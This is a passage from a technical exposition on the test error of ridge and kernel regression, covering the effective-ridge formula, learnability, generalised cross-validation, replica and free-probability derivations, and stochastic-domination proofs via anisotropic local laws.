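of the true weight βⱼ. Directions with variance well above κ come through almost intact, and directions well below κ almost vanish. The two degrees of freedom are df₁ = Σⱼ Lⱼ and df₂ = Σⱼ Lⱼ². Both count the directions the model fits, but df₂ gives less credit to a half-fitted one.

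In this notation the numerator of the test error is Σⱼ (1 − Lⱼ)²ηⱼβⱼ² + σ². Signal in a direction with Lⱼ near zero adds to it as label noise does, so the test error can peak even when the labels contain no noise. Atanasov and colleagues simulate such a case, with 10 directions of variance 1, 100 of variance 0.01 and 10,000 of variance 0.00001. When the sample size is right for learning one group, the signal in the lower-variance groups acts as noise.

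The denominator comes from feedback. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, study kernel regression, which is ridge regression on a large or infinite set of features that a similarity function defines implicitly. They find that the fitted weight along direction j, scaled so that the direction has unit variance, varies between training sets with variance E·Lⱼ²/n, where E is the test error itself. The reason is that the part of each label the model fails to predict looks like noise to the regression, whether or not it is noise, and this part has variance E. Summing over directions gives

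E = Σⱼ (1 − Lⱼ)²ηⱼβⱼ² + σ² + E·df₂/n,

and solving for E gives back the formula.

This suggests a different split of the error from the one in the first section, where the bias was the error that remains with noiseless labels for one fixed X. Atanasov and colleagues and Simon and colleagues average the fitted weights over training sets as well, so their bias is only Σⱼ (1 − Lⱼ)²ηⱼβⱼ² and their variance is E·df₂/n. The total is the same. Averaging the predictions of many models, each trained on its own n examples, could remove exactly the fraction df₂/n of the test error.

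### An example with strong and weak directions

Take n = 200, σ² = 0.25 and λ → 0, with 100 directions of variance 1 and 1,000 directions of variance 0.05. The equation df₁(κ) = n reads

100/(1 + κ) + 50/(0.05 + κ) = 200,

and its positive solution is κ = 0.3475. A strong direction has L = 0.742 and a weak one has L = 0.126. Hence df₂ = 55.1 + 15.8 ≈ 71, and the factor 1/(1 − df₂/n) is 1.55.

Let the signal variance be 1, so that always predicting zero has a test error of 1.25. If the whole signal lies in the strong directions, the predicted test error is 1.55 × (0.258² + 0.25) = 0.49. If it lies in the weak directions, the predicted error is 1.55 × (0.874² + 0.25) = 1.57, which is worse than predicting zero. With white-noise inputs and the same n and p, the predicted error would be 1.12 for every target.

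The same calculation at other sample sizes gives the following test errors.

| n | κ | df₂ | Signal in strong directions | Signal in weak directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.39 | 9 | 0.91 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 0.967 | 28 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| 200 | 0.347 | 71 | 0.49 | 1.57 |
| 400 | 0.111 | 177 | 0.47 | 1.30 |
| 800 | 0.021 | 589 | 0.95 | 1.28 |
| 2,200 | 0 | 1,100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both columns go to infinity at n = p = 1,100. For the strong target, the weak directions prevent the peak that the strong directions alone would produce at n = 100. At n = 200 the weak directions contribute 0.22 to κ·df₁(κ)/n, and this contribution plays the same role as λ in the equation for κ. The 100 strong directions therefore behave as if they had a ridge penalty of 0.22. This penalty is close to ideal for the strong target, since the best explicit λ, about 0.045, lowers the test error only from 0.490 to 0.485.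 No penalty helps much for the weak target. The best one is so large that the model's predictions are close to zero, which gives a test error of 1.245.

With a weak target, 50 examples are worse than none. Simon and colleagues derive when this happens. For noiseless labels and no penalty, the first few examples raise the test error of a target along direction j if

ηⱼ < Σₖ ηₖ²/(2·Σₖ ηₖ).

In this example the threshold is 0.34, which lies between the two variances. The fit puts the little signal it captures in the high-variance directions, although that signal comes from a low-variance one. This effect occurs for any spectrum once the variance in the target's direction is low enough, whereas double descent needs a spectrum that ends or drops sharply.

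The quadratic-form step is fairly accurate here. For Gaussian inputs, the same calculus predicts that qᵢ typically deviates from its common value by a fraction √(2df₂/(1 − df₂/n))/df₁, which is about 7% in the example at n = 200. This error depends roughly on the number of directions the model fits, so a large p does not make it small when a few directions dominate Σ.

### A fixed budget, and how to spend it

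Simon and colleagues call Lⱼ the learnability of direction j, and prove a rule about it that needs no approximation. Take a target function f with variance one, train on noiseless labels from f, and define its learnability as the average over test inputs of f times the fitted function. For a target along the j-th eigenvector uⱼ of Σ, this is uⱼᵀRΣ̂uⱼ. The sum over all directions is then

tr(RΣ̂) = Σₖ sₖ/(sₖ + λ),

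where the sₖ are the eigenvalues of Σ̂. At most n of them are nonzero, so the learnabilities of all directions sum to at most n. For λ → 0 the sum is exactly n, provided that the n inputs are linearly independent. This holds for every training set, and for any complete set of orthogonal targets in place of the eigenvectors. The deterministic formula respects it, since the equation for κ can be written as df₁(κ) = n(1 − λ/κ). In the example, 74.2 units of the budget go to the 100 strong directions and 125.8 to the 1,000 weak ones.

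The directions compete for this budget. Simon and colleagues also prove that raising the variance of one direction, with the rest fixed, can only help that direction and hurt the others. Without a penalty, each new example adds one unit to the budget. The formula divides that unit in proportion to Lⱼ(1 − Lⱼ), so directions with Lⱼ near 1/2 gain the most. At n = 200, about 15% of the unit goes to the strong group.

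The limit on total learnability also shows that some targets take very many examples to learn. Simon and colleagues apply it to the parity of d bits, which is 1 or −1 depending on whether the number of ones is odd. If the kernel treats all rotations of the input alike and d is odd, the full parity has the smallest learnability among 2^(d−1) parities of subsets of the bits. Since the learnabilities sum to at most n, the full parity's learnability is at most n/2^(d−1), and its test error is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². For 21 bits, reducing the error to half that of predicting zero takes at least 307,000 examples.

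For a fixed Σ, a target's difficulty depends on how its signal variance is spread over the eigenvectors. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) measures this by C(k), the share of the signal variance in the k strongest directions. If two targets have the same total signal and noise, and one has a larger C(k) for every k, the formula predicts a lower test error for that target at every sample size. This is because κ does not depend on β, and the weight (1 − Lⱼ)² on the signal in the numerator falls as ηⱼ rises. The ranking does not extend to two different kernels, because changing the kernel changes κ as well as C(k).

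Canatar and colleagues compared telling 0s from 1s with telling 8s from 9s on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They used the kernel for an infinitely wide two-layer network under lazy training. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but C(k) rose faster for 0s and 1s, and the test error on that task fell faster with n. The formula closely matched both measured error curves. They computed its inputs by diagonalising the kernel on the entire dataset, including the test examples, because the true Σ is unknown.

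### Estimating the test error from the training data

Simon and colleagues call the formula an "omniscient" estimate, since it needs Σ, β and σ², which a practitioner does not have. Generalised cross-validation, or GCV, avoids all three. Let β̂₋ᵢ be the ridge weights computed without example i. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives, exactly,

yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ̂ = (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ̂₋ᵢ)/(1 + qᵢ).

The left side is the training error on example i. The numerator on the right is the error on an example that β̂₋ᵢ has never seen, so the average of its square over the n examples should be close to the test error. The quadratic-form and leave-one-out steps make every 1 + qᵢ approximately κ/λ. Squaring and averaging,

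test error ≈ training error × (κ/λ)².

Canatar and colleagues, using the replica method, and Atanasov and colleagues, using resolvents, arrive at the same relation.

The data also supply the ratio κ/λ. The leverage of example i is qᵢ/(1 + qᵢ), and the leverages sum to tr(Σ̂R), so the average of 1/(1 + qᵢ) is exactly 1 − tr(Σ̂R)/n. This gives the estimator

GCV = training error/(1 − tr(Σ̂R)/n)²,

which Atanasov and colleagues trace to Craven and Wahba (1978) and to Golub and co-authors (1979). One can compute it for many values of λ and keep the penalty with the smallest estimate.

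With λ = 0.1 in the example at n = 200, κ is 0.492 and the multiplier (κ/λ)² is about 24. The strong target should then have a training error of 0.020 and a test error of 0.49, and the weak target a training error of 0.061 and a test error of 1.47. The multiplier is the same for both because it depends only on the inputs and the penalty.

In the ridgeless limit with p > n the training error is zero and the multiplier infinite. Their product still has a finite limit, which appears on rewriting the estimator with the n × n matrix K = XXᵀ/n:

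GCV = n·yᵀ(K + λI)⁻²y/(tr(K + λI)⁻¹)².

The factors of λ cancel. Atanasov and colleagues point out that this is the kernel alignment risk estimator, which Jacot and co-authors derived for kernel regression in 2020. GCV works well on features from neural networks, but it fails if the training examples are correlated, because near-copies of a left-out example then stay in the training set.

### The replica method

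Physicists derived the test-error formula before most statisticians did. Simon and colleagues credit Sollich with deriving it first, in a 2001 study of Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method whose average prediction is the same as that of kernel ridge regression. Canatar and colleagues derive it with the replica method, which comes from the physics of disordered materials.

The method begins with an integral over all possible weight vectors b,

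Z = ∫ exp(−θH(b)) db, with H(b) = ‖y − Xb‖²/(2nλ) + ‖b‖²/2.

The ridge solution minimises H, and for large θ nearly all of the integral comes from values of b near it. We can therefore obtain the excess test error of ridge regression by adding J times the excess test error of b to the exponent, differentiating log Z with respect to J at J = 0, and letting θ grow. The remaining step is to average log Z over training sets.

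The calculation must average log Z rather than Z, because rare outcomes dominate the mean of Z. Bordelon, Shan and colleagues illustrate this in *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist* with the quantity Y = 2^X, where X is the number of heads in n coin tosses. The mean of Y is (3/2)ⁿ, but a typical value is about 2^(n/2). For 100 tosses, the mean is about 360 times the typical value, because rare sequences with unusually many heads dominate it. These sequences don't dominate the average of log Y.

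Averages of logarithms are hard and averages of powers are easy, so the method uses the identity

average of log Z = slope at m = 0 of log(average of Zᵐ).

For the coin tosses, the average of Yᵐ is ((1 + 2ᵐ)/2)ⁿ. The slope of its logarithm at m = 0 is (n/2)·log 2, which is the correct average of log Y. That formula holds for every real m. For ridge regression, the calculation works only for whole numbers m, where Zᵐ is an integral over m weight vectors, called replicas, that share the same training data.

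Each training example enters this integral through the m errors y − xᵀb₁, …, y − xᵀbₘ. Canatar and colleagues treat these errors as jointly Gaussian. Averaging over the data then depends on the replicas only through the m × m matrix with entries

C_ab = (b_a − β)ᵀΣ(b_b − β) + σ².

For large n a single matrix C dominates the integral. They assume that C is replica-symmetric, meaning that its diagonal entries are all equal and its off-diagonal entries are all equal. This is plausible because H has only one minimum, so the replicas cannot settle into different solutions. After this step m appears in the result as an ordinary number, and they let it go to zero. The off-diagonal entry of C is the test error, and κ comes from the difference between the diagonal and off-diagonal entries.

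The unproved step is letting m go to zero. A function's values at whole numbers do not determine its slope at zero. For example, adding sin(πm) changes the slope by π without changing any of those values. Ruling out such terms requires information about how the average of Zᵐ behaves for fractional m, which the calculation does not provide. Bordelon and colleagues call this step non-rigorous. They also warn that the method takes the limits of large θ, large system size and small m in whatever order is convenient.

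### Free probability

Atanasov and colleagues derive κ in a few lines using free probability, a theory of random objects that do not commute. The sample covariance is Σ̂ = Σ^{1/2}WΣ^{1/2}, where W = ZᵀZ/n is the sample covariance of white noise. They treat sampling as multiplying the true covariance Σ by noise W, and look for a function of a matrix that turns products of matrices into products of numbers.

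That function is the S-transform. For a p × p matrix A, set t_A(z) = (1/p)·tr[A(zI − A)⁻¹] and define S_A through

t_A(z) = 1/(z·S_A(t_A(z)) − 1).

If Σ and W are free, a condition on how their eigenvectors relate, then the S-transform of Σ̂ is S_Σ·S_W. Inserting this product into the definition shows that t_Σ̂(z) = t_Σ(z·S_W). At z = −λ this becomes

tr Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ tr Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹, with κ = λ·S_W.

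For white noise, S_W = 1/(1 − df₁/n), so κ = λ/(1 − df₁/n), which is again the equation for the effective ridge. The factor κ/λ is the 1 + q from the leave-one-out calculation, and in free probability it is the S-transform of the sampling noise.

The argument relies on the assumption of freeness. Two large matrices A and B are free if every alternating product of polynomials in A and polynomials in B, each shifted to have average eigenvalue zero, has an average eigenvalue that goes to zero in the limit. For instance, if A and B each have trace zero, then (1/p)·tr(ABAB) must go to zero. Matrices that share their eigenvectors violate this, because ABAB then equals A²B², whose eigenvalues are never negative. Roughly, freeness requires the eigenvectors of B to look like a random rotation of those of A. When z is Gaussian, the eigenvectors of W are exactly a random rotation and freeness is a theorem,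 but other inputs need a separate proof.

### Why agreement is not a proof

The leave-one-out, replica and free-probability calculations share little algebra, so their agreement is good evidence that they contain no algebraic mistakes. Simon and colleagues compared expressions for the variance of the fitted function and found an extra term in the published supplement of Canatar and colleagues, which the later online version corrects. They found another extra term in the formula of Jacot and co-authors, which hardly affects the test error but matters for the variance along a single direction. For Gaussian inputs, agreement with the other calculations also supports the risky step m → 0 in the replica calculation.

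The agreement between these calculations is much weaker evidence that the predictions hold for non-Gaussian inputs, because each calculation treats the inputs as if they were Gaussian at its key step. The leave-one-out calculation assumes that xᵀAx is close to tr(ΣA), the replica calculation assumes Gaussian errors, and the free-probability calculation assumes that W has the S-transform and eigenvectors of Gaussian white noise. Data that violate one of these assumptions will often violate all of them.

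For example, suppose each input has √p in one of its p coordinates, chosen uniformly at random, and zeros elsewhere. Apart from a nonzero mean that vanishes for large p, the features are uncorrelated with variance one, so Σ is effectively the identity, but they are far from independent. With noiseless labels, the ridgeless estimator recovers the weight of every coordinate that appeared in the training data and sets the others to zero. A given coordinate is missing from the training data with probability (1 − 1/p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/p), so the test error is r²e^(−1/γ) on average. At γ = 2 this is 0.61r², whereas all of the heuristic derivations give 0.50r².

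Sollich and Halees reached a similar conclusion in general form in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*. They used an exactly solvable learning problem to show that no approximation built from the eigenvalues alone can be accurate for every input distribution. Earlier approximations of this kind usually enclose the true learning curve, and Sollich at first hoped they were strict bounds. Sollich and Halees disproved this with counterexamples, according to the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021).

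Experiments on real data are a more independent check, because real images are not Gaussian. Canatar and colleagues also tested the formula with a Gaussian kernel on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The predictions followed the measured test errors, including the peak that appeared when they added label noise. They found the formula accurate on average even for a few training examples, though the errors from single training sets of that size varied widely.

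The formula has been proved in some cases. For inputs of the form x = Σ^{1/2}z, the results of Hastie and colleagues and of Stark and Dörnemann confirm it under conditions on z and Σ. For kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs, Atanasov and colleagues cite proofs for inputs distributed uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere. They also cite low-dimensional inputs for which the formula fails. The case of infinitely many features and no penalty is also unsettled, because it is unclear whether one can let λ go to zero and the number of features go to infinity in either order.

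## Stochastic domination and the first full proofs

The leave-one-out calculation replaces a random quadratic form by its mean once for every training example. A proof of the test-error formula has to bound the errors from all n replacements together and carry them through the equation for κ. It should also cover any penalty λ that an analyst picks after looking at the data. Tracking every constant would make the argument hard to follow, so most proofs in this area use stochastic domination, written ≺, a notation for inequalities that hold up to small powers of n. Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, credit Erdős and co-authors (2013) with the notion and use it to keep only the dominant term in n.

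### The definition

Let ξ and ζ be nonnegative random quantities that depend on n and perhaps on a label u, such as the index of a training example. Then ξ ≺ ζ means that for every ε > 0 and every D > 0 there is a threshold n₀(ε, D) such that

P(ξ(u) > n^ε·ζ(u)) ≤ n^(−D) for all n ≥ n₀(ε, D) and all u.

Here ε is a small exponent, unrelated to the label noise. It sets how far ξ may exceed ζ, and D sets how rarely ξ may exceed ζ by more than that. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, factors such as 100 or (log n)³ don't affect the relation, but a factor of n^0.01 does.

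Ma and Misiakiewicz (2026), in *The Anisotropic Local Law for Sample Covariance Matrices Under Quadratic-Form Concentration*, write the right-hand side as C(ε, D)·n^(−D) and require the inequality for every n. Their definition is equivalent, because applying it with D + 1 gives the bound C(ε, D + 1)·n^(−D−1), which is at most n^(−D) once n ≥ C(ε, D + 1). Conversely, a large enough C(ε, D) makes their bound at least 1 for n < n₀, so the inequality holds trivially there.

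A standard Gaussian variable g satisfies |g| ≺ 1, because P(|g| > n^ε) is at most 2·exp(−n^(2ε)/2), which eventually falls below every power of 1/n. The largest of n² such variables is typically about 2√(log n). It is also ≺ 1, because its chance of exceeding n^ε is at most n² times the chance for a single variable.

A heavy-tailed variable ξ need not satisfy ξ ≺ 1. For example, if ξ has Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, |ξ| exceeds n^0.1 with probability of order n^(−0.5), so the definition fails at ε = 0.1 and D = 1. For a variable whose distribution does not change with n, ξ ≺ 1 holds exactly when all its moments are finite. Finite moments imply ξ ≺ 1 by Markov's inequality, P(|ξ| > n^ε) ≤ E|ξ|^k·n^(−kε), with k larger than D/ε. This is why theorems that use ≺ tend to assume finite moments of every order.

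The label u matters because the threshold n₀ has to be the same for every u. Suppose ξᵢ equals n when i > n/2 and 0 otherwise. For each fixed i, ξᵢ is 0 once n ≥ 2i, yet the largest of ξ₁, …, ξₙ is always n. Without a common threshold, bounds on single examples would not imply a bound that holds for all of them at once.

### Combining bounds

In *Lectures on the local semicircle law for Wigner matrices*, Benaych-Georges and Knowles (2016) prove the basic rules for ≺ with a union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities.

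- **Sums.** If ξ(v) ≺ ζ(v) for each of n^C labels v, with a common threshold, then Σ ξ(v) ≺ Σ ζ(v). The n^C failure probabilities add up to at most n^C·n^(−D−C) = n^(−D), since D + C is as good a choice as D.
- **Products.** If ξ₁ ≺ ζ₁ and ξ₂ ≺ ζ₂, then ξ₁ξ₂ ≺ ζ₁ζ₂. Each factor uses up half of ε.
- **Absorption.** If ξ ≺ ζ + n^(−τ)ξ for some fixed τ > 0, then ξ ≺ ζ. With ε below τ, the second term on the right is less than half of ξ for large n, and it can move to the left. The lectures use this step for bounds in which the unknown error reappears on the right-hand side.

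A bound for each fixed λ extends to all λ in an interval [a, b] with a > 0. A grid with spacing 1/n has about (b − a)n points, so the union bound covers the whole grid. Between neighbouring points, uᵀRu changes by at most 1/(a²n) for a unit vector u, because the derivative of R in λ is −R² and the eigenvalues of R are at most 1/a. The deterministic equivalent changes by no more than that. The bound then holds on a single event for all λ in [a, b], including one that GCV picks from the same data.

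A grid on the unit sphere in p dimensions needs a number of points exponential in p, so a union bound over the grid fails when the failure probability at each point is bounded only by n^(−D). A better proof could not extend the result to all directions at once, because the equivalent of R is wrong along directions chosen from the data, such as the top eigenvector of Σ̂.

Stochastic domination can also be chained only a number of times that doesn't grow with n. For example, if ξₖ = 2ᵏ, then ξₖ₊₁ ≺ ξₖ for every k, but after log₂ n steps the last term is n times the first, so the first no longer dominates it.

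Expectations are the other common trap. A variable that equals eⁿ with probability e^(−√n) and 0 otherwise is ≺ any positive constant, yet its mean is enormous. To pass from ξ ≺ ζ to a bound on the mean of ξ, for non-random ζ, one needs a crude bound such as E ξ² ≤ n^C. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

E ξ ≤ n^ε·ζ + n^((C−D)/2),

and a large D makes the last term negligible, provided that ζ itself is not smaller than every power of 1/n. For ridge regression with a fixed penalty the crude bound comes free, because no eigenvalue of R exceeds 1/λ. Ma and Misiakiewicz assume for the same purpose that the moments of ‖x‖ grow no faster than some power of the dimension.

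### The three steps with their errors

**Quadratic forms.** Take inputs x = Σ^{1/2}z as before, and suppose that the entries of z have finite moments of every order. Then xᵀAx = Σⱼₖ Bⱼₖzⱼzₖ with B = Σ^{1/2}AΣ^{1/2}. The large-deviation bounds of Benaych-Georges and Knowles control the diagonal part, Σⱼ Bⱼⱼ(zⱼ² − 1), and the off-diagonal part separately. Each is ≺ ‖B‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of B. Since Σ has bounded eigenvalues,

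|xᵀAx − tr(ΣA)| ≺ ‖A‖_F

for every A that is independent of x.

With A = R₋ᵢ/n, this bounds the error of the quadratic-form step: at fixed λ it is ≺ n^(−1/2) for each example. The leave-one-out error is of order 1/n, as before, and a union bound over the n examples gives

maxᵢ |qᵢ − q| ≺ n^(−1/2), with q = tr(ΣR)/n.

**The residual.** These errors now have to pass into the equation for κ. Define an empirical version κ̂ by λ/κ̂ = 1 − tr(Σ̂R)/n, the ratio that GCV computes from the data. The true κ solves 1 = λ/κ + df₁(κ)/n. Put κ̂ into this equation and call the mismatch r:

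r = 1 − λ/κ̂ − df₁(κ̂)/n.

Removing one example at a time, as before, gives the exact formula

r = (1/n)·Σᵢ [xᵢᵀAᵢxᵢ − tr(ΣA)]/(n(1 + qᵢ)),

where Aᵢ = κ̂(Σ + κ̂I)⁻¹R₋ᵢ and A is the same product with R in place of R₋ᵢ. So r is an average of n quadratic-form errors. The matrix κ̂(Σ + κ̂I)⁻¹ has no eigenvalue above 1, which means that every term is ≺ n^(−1/2), and so is r. One detail needs care, because κ̂ depends on all the examples and Aᵢ is therefore not quite independent of xᵢ. But κ̂ is a single number. One can prove the bound with a fixed number in its place and then use a grid to cover all possible values at once.

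**Fluctuation averaging.** Bounding the terms one by one ignores cancellation between them. Up to an error of order 1/n, r is proportional to the average of

Yᵢ = [xᵢᵀAᵢxᵢ − tr(ΣAᵢ)]/n,

each of which has mean zero given the other examples. The Yᵢ are dependent, but so weakly that their average is of order 1/n, as it would be for independent terms.

The mean square of the average is (1/n²)·Σᵢⱼ E[YᵢYⱼ]. The n diagonal terms are of order 1/n each and contribute 1/n² in total. For i ≠ j, let Yᵢ′ be Yᵢ computed without example j, and Yⱼ′ be Yⱼ computed without example i. The product Yᵢ′Yⱼ has mean zero, because Yᵢ′ does not involve xⱼ and Yⱼ averages to zero over xⱼ. The same holds for YᵢYⱼ′ and for Yᵢ′Yⱼ′. What remains is

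E[YᵢYⱼ] = E[(Yᵢ − Yᵢ′)(Yⱼ − Yⱼ′)].

Removing one more example changes Yᵢ by only about 1/n, so each off-diagonal term is of order 1/n². There are about n² of them, so after dividing by the n² from squaring the average, they too contribute 1/n² in total. The average is therefore typically of size 1/n.

To prove a bound with ≺, we need the same estimate for every fixed even moment of the average, not just a typical size, and then we apply Markov's inequality. The number of index patterns grows quickly with the order of the moment, and organising them takes up most of a full proof.

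**Stability.** A small residual is useful only if the equation for κ turns it into a small error in κ. At fixed λ it does. Both −λ/k and −df₁(k)/n increase with k, so between κ and κ̂ the mismatch changes by at least as much as −λ/k does on its own. Therefore

|1/κ̂ − 1/κ| ≤ |r|/λ,

and κ̂ agrees with κ up to an error ≺ 1/n.

When the residual r is small, it produces an error κ̂ − κ ≈ κr/(1 − df₂/n), which has the same denominator as the test-error formula. In the earlier example with 100 strong and 1,000 weak directions, at n = 200 and λ = 0.1, this gives 1.4κr, while the simple bound gives 4.9κr.

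Stability is more delicate at complex values of the spectral parameter. Benaych-Georges and Knowles treat Wigner matrices, which are symmetric with independent entries on and above the diagonal. The Stieltjes transform of their eigenvalues nearly solves the quadratic u² + zu + 1 = 0. The two roots merge at the edge of the spectrum, where a residual r can move the solution by as much as √|r|. A proof there must also show that the random solution stays near the correct root. Ridge regression avoids both problems because its equation has only one positive solution.

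### The anisotropic local law

The three steps control traces. The bias depends on R along the single direction β, and for that the standard reference is a theorem of Knowles and Yin (2016), in *Anisotropic local laws for random matrices*. It concerns the resolvent (Σ̂ − zI)⁻¹ at a complex number z = E + iω with ω > 0. (Here z is no longer the vector behind an input.) Let m(z) be the solution with positive imaginary part of

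z = −1/m + (1/n)·Σⱼ ηⱼ/(1 + ηⱼm),

where the ηⱼ are the eigenvalues of Σ, as before. At z = −λ the solution is m = 1/κ. The law states that, for all non-random unit vectors u and v,

|uᵀ(Σ̂ − zI)⁻¹v + uᵀ(z(I + m(z)Σ))⁻¹v| ≺ Ψ(z),

Ψ(z) = √(Im m(z)/(nω)) + 1/(nω).

The error is only 1/(nω) for the average of the diagonal entries of the companion resolvent (XXᵀ/n − zI)⁻¹. The bounds hold uniformly for ω down to n^(−1+τ), for any fixed τ > 0, as long as z stays a fixed distance from 0.

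The number ω sets the resolution, since the imaginary part of the resolvent's trace is the eigenvalue histogram smoothed over a window of width ω. The eigenvalues are about 1/n apart, so the law remains valid for windows that contain only slightly more than one eigenvalue. The law is called "local" for this reason, and "anisotropic" because the equivalent need not be a multiple of the identity.

The first term of Ψ comes from the quadratic-form step. With A = R/n, the error is ‖R‖_F/n. Every resolvent satisfies RR* = (Im R)/ω, where R* is the conjugate transpose, so ‖R‖_F/n equals √((Im tr R)/ω)/n, which is of the same order as √(Im m/(nω)).

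This derivation is circular, since it uses a bound on tr R to prove one. Benaych-Georges and Knowles avoid this in their proof for Wigner matrices by starting at ω = 1, where R cannot be large, and lowering ω in steps of n^(−3). The bound at each value of ω gives a rough bound at the next, which the argument then sharpens. This takes about n³ steps, each with failure probability n^(−D), and the total failure probability stays small because D can be arbitrarily large. The factors n^ε do not accumulate, because every step proves the sharp bound again.

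Knowles and Yin first prove their law for Gaussian inputs and then extend it to other inputs. They take each entry of the data matrix from the non-Gaussian matrix with probability θ and from a Gaussian one otherwise. As θ goes from 0 to 1, they bound the rate of change of a high moment of the error in terms of the moment itself, so if the moment is small at θ = 0, it is still small at θ = 1. They repeat this comparison a fixed number of times, multiplying ω by n^(−δ) each time.

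Inside the spectrum the law requires regularity conditions. The eigenvalue density must not come close to zero in the interior, for example, and Knowles and Yin note that the result can otherwise be false. These conditions concern only values of z near the spectrum, and −λ is not near it. Away from the spectrum the law needs no such conditions, and the error reduces to the first term of Ψ, even as ω goes to zero. At z = −λ that term becomes

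1/(κ·√(n(1 − df₂/n))),

because Im m/ω tends to the derivative of m, which is 1/(κ²(1 − df₂/n)). In the strong-and-weak example at λ = 0.1 this is 0.17, whereas the equivalent of uᵀRu along a strong direction is 3.3.

This theorem requires the entries of z to be independent. Ma and Misiakiewicz obtain the same error bound assuming only the quadratic-form estimate |xᵀAx − tr(ΣA)| ≺ ‖A‖_F, which many inputs with dependent coordinates satisfy.

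### From the law to the test error

Hastie and colleagues build their test-error theorem on this law. A short reduction shows why the law is strong enough at fixed λ. Recall that the bias equals −λ² times the derivative at J = 0 of βᵀR_Jβ, with R_J = (Σ̂ + JΣ + λI)⁻¹. Set C = I + (J/λ)Σ. Then

R_J = C^{−1/2}(C^{−1/2}Σ̂C^{−1/2} + λI)⁻¹C^{−1/2}.

The matrix C^{−1/2}Σ̂C^{−1/2} is a sample covariance matrix with population covariance C^{−1/2}ΣC^{−1/2}. The law therefore applies to it for each small J, with C^{−1/2}β as the fixed direction, and gives βᵀR_Jβ up to an error ≺ n^(−1/2).

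The law approximates βᵀR_Jβ, but the bias requires its derivative in J. This derivative can be approximated by evaluating βᵀR_Jβ at k values of J spaced t apart and differentiating the polynomial through them. The errors of the law contribute about n^(−1/2)/t, and the polynomial approximation contributes about t^(k−1). With t = n^(−δ) and k large enough, the total error is at most of order n^(−1/2+δ). Since δ > 0 can be arbitrarily small, the error in the bias is ≺ n^(−1/2). The variance requires only a derivative in λ, which Cauchy's integral formula controls because the law also holds at complex z.

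The theorem of Hastie and colleagues requires the following, for some constant M.

- The inputs are x = Σ^{1/2}z. The entries of z are independent with mean zero and variance one, and their k-th moments are at most Cₖ for every k.
- The eigenvalues of Σ are at most M, and the average of their inverses is at most M.
- The ratio γ = p/n lies between 1/M and M and differs from 1 by at least 1/M.
- The penalty lies between n^(−2/3+1/M) and M, and either λ or the smallest eigenvalue of Σ exceeds 1/M.

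Then for every D and ε, with probability at least 1 − Cn^(−D), the bias differs from its predicted value by at most

C‖β‖²/(λ·n^((1−ε)/2)),

and the variance by at most C/(λ²·n^((1−ε)/2)).

The constant does not depend on the particular Σ or β, and the predicted values use the actual eigenvalues of Σ at the given p. Earlier asymptotic theorems for general β, by Wu and Xu and by Richards and co-authors, instead assume a sequence of problems in which the spectrum of Σ converges. Hastie and colleagues also prove a version for identically distributed entries with slightly more than four finite moments, but it too requires the spectrum to converge, and it gives almost sure convergence without a rate.

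The condition on the inverse eigenvalues excludes many realistic spectra. For example, if ηⱼ = 1/j, the average of the inverses is (p + 1)/2, which grows with p and eventually exceeds any constant M. Such spectra need dimension-free bounds of a different kind.

### Why the ridgeless limit is harder

At fixed λ, ‖R‖ ≤ 1/λ for every data matrix, and nearly every step above uses this bound. The bound no longer applies without a penalty, and for p > n the zero eigenvalues of Σ̂ make R diverge as λ → 0. In addition, the anisotropic local law covers only z at least a fixed distance from 0, whereas the ridgeless limit takes z to 0.

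One solution is to compare the ridgeless estimator with ridge regression at a small penalty λ. If the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ̂ stay above a positive constant, the penalty changes the bias and variance by an amount of order λ. For the ridgeless theorem, Hastie and colleagues assume that the smallest eigenvalue of Σ exceeds 1/M. This assumption and the gap between γ and 1 keep the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ̂ away from zero with high probability.

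A smaller penalty λ brings ridge regression closer to the ridgeless estimator but weakens the ridge bound, whose variance part grows like 1/(λ²√n). Setting λ = n^(−1/6) balances the two errors at about n^(−1/6) each. The ridgeless theorem has the slightly smaller exponent 1/7, which absorbs the factor n^ε.

Hastie and colleagues do not think the exponent 1/7 is optimal, since a central-limit heuristic suggests n^(−1/2) here as well. At n = 200, n^(−1/7) is 0.47 before multiplying by any constant, whereas in the exact Gaussian calculation with p = 400, the excess error had a standard deviation of only 0.035 across training sets and a mean within 0.001 of the formula.

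### What the hidden constants leave open

Although Benaych-Georges and Knowles describe ≺ as an object that "very rarely needs to be unwrapped", getting a bound for a specific sample size, such as 10,000 training examples, requires going back to its definition, which contains an unspecified constant C(ε, D).

At ε = 0.1, the factor n^ε is only about 2.5 for n = 10⁴ and 4 for n = 10⁶, but the inequality may not yet hold at these sizes. For example, the largest absolute value among n independent standard Gaussian variables is ≺ 1. At n = 10⁴, however, about 120 of them exceed n^0.1 = 2.5 in absolute value, so max |gᵢ| ≤ n^0.1 is practically certain to fail. The expected number of variables above the bound falls below one only at about n = 25 million.

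For a single Gaussian variable with ε = 0.1 and D = 1, the best constant is about 160. In a random-matrix proof the constant comes from high moments and can be far larger. For example, Markov's inequality with ε = 0.1 and D = 2 uses the 20th moment, which for a Gaussian variable is 654,729,075. At n = 10⁴ this gives a bound of 6.5 on P(|g| > 2.5), but the true probability is 0.012.

Benaych-Georges and Knowles point out that one can sharpen the bounds in this notation by replacing n^ε with powers of log n and n^(−D) with exponentially small probabilities. They call this extension routine but tedious.

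Stark and Dörnemann state their ridge bounds in the older notation O_P. A quantity is O_P(n^(−1/2)) if, for every δ > 0, there is a constant K such that the quantity exceeds K·n^(−1/2) with probability at most δ for all large n. Neither kind of bound implies the other. The variable with five degrees of freedom is O_P(1) but not ≺ 1, and log n is ≺ 1 but not O_P(1).

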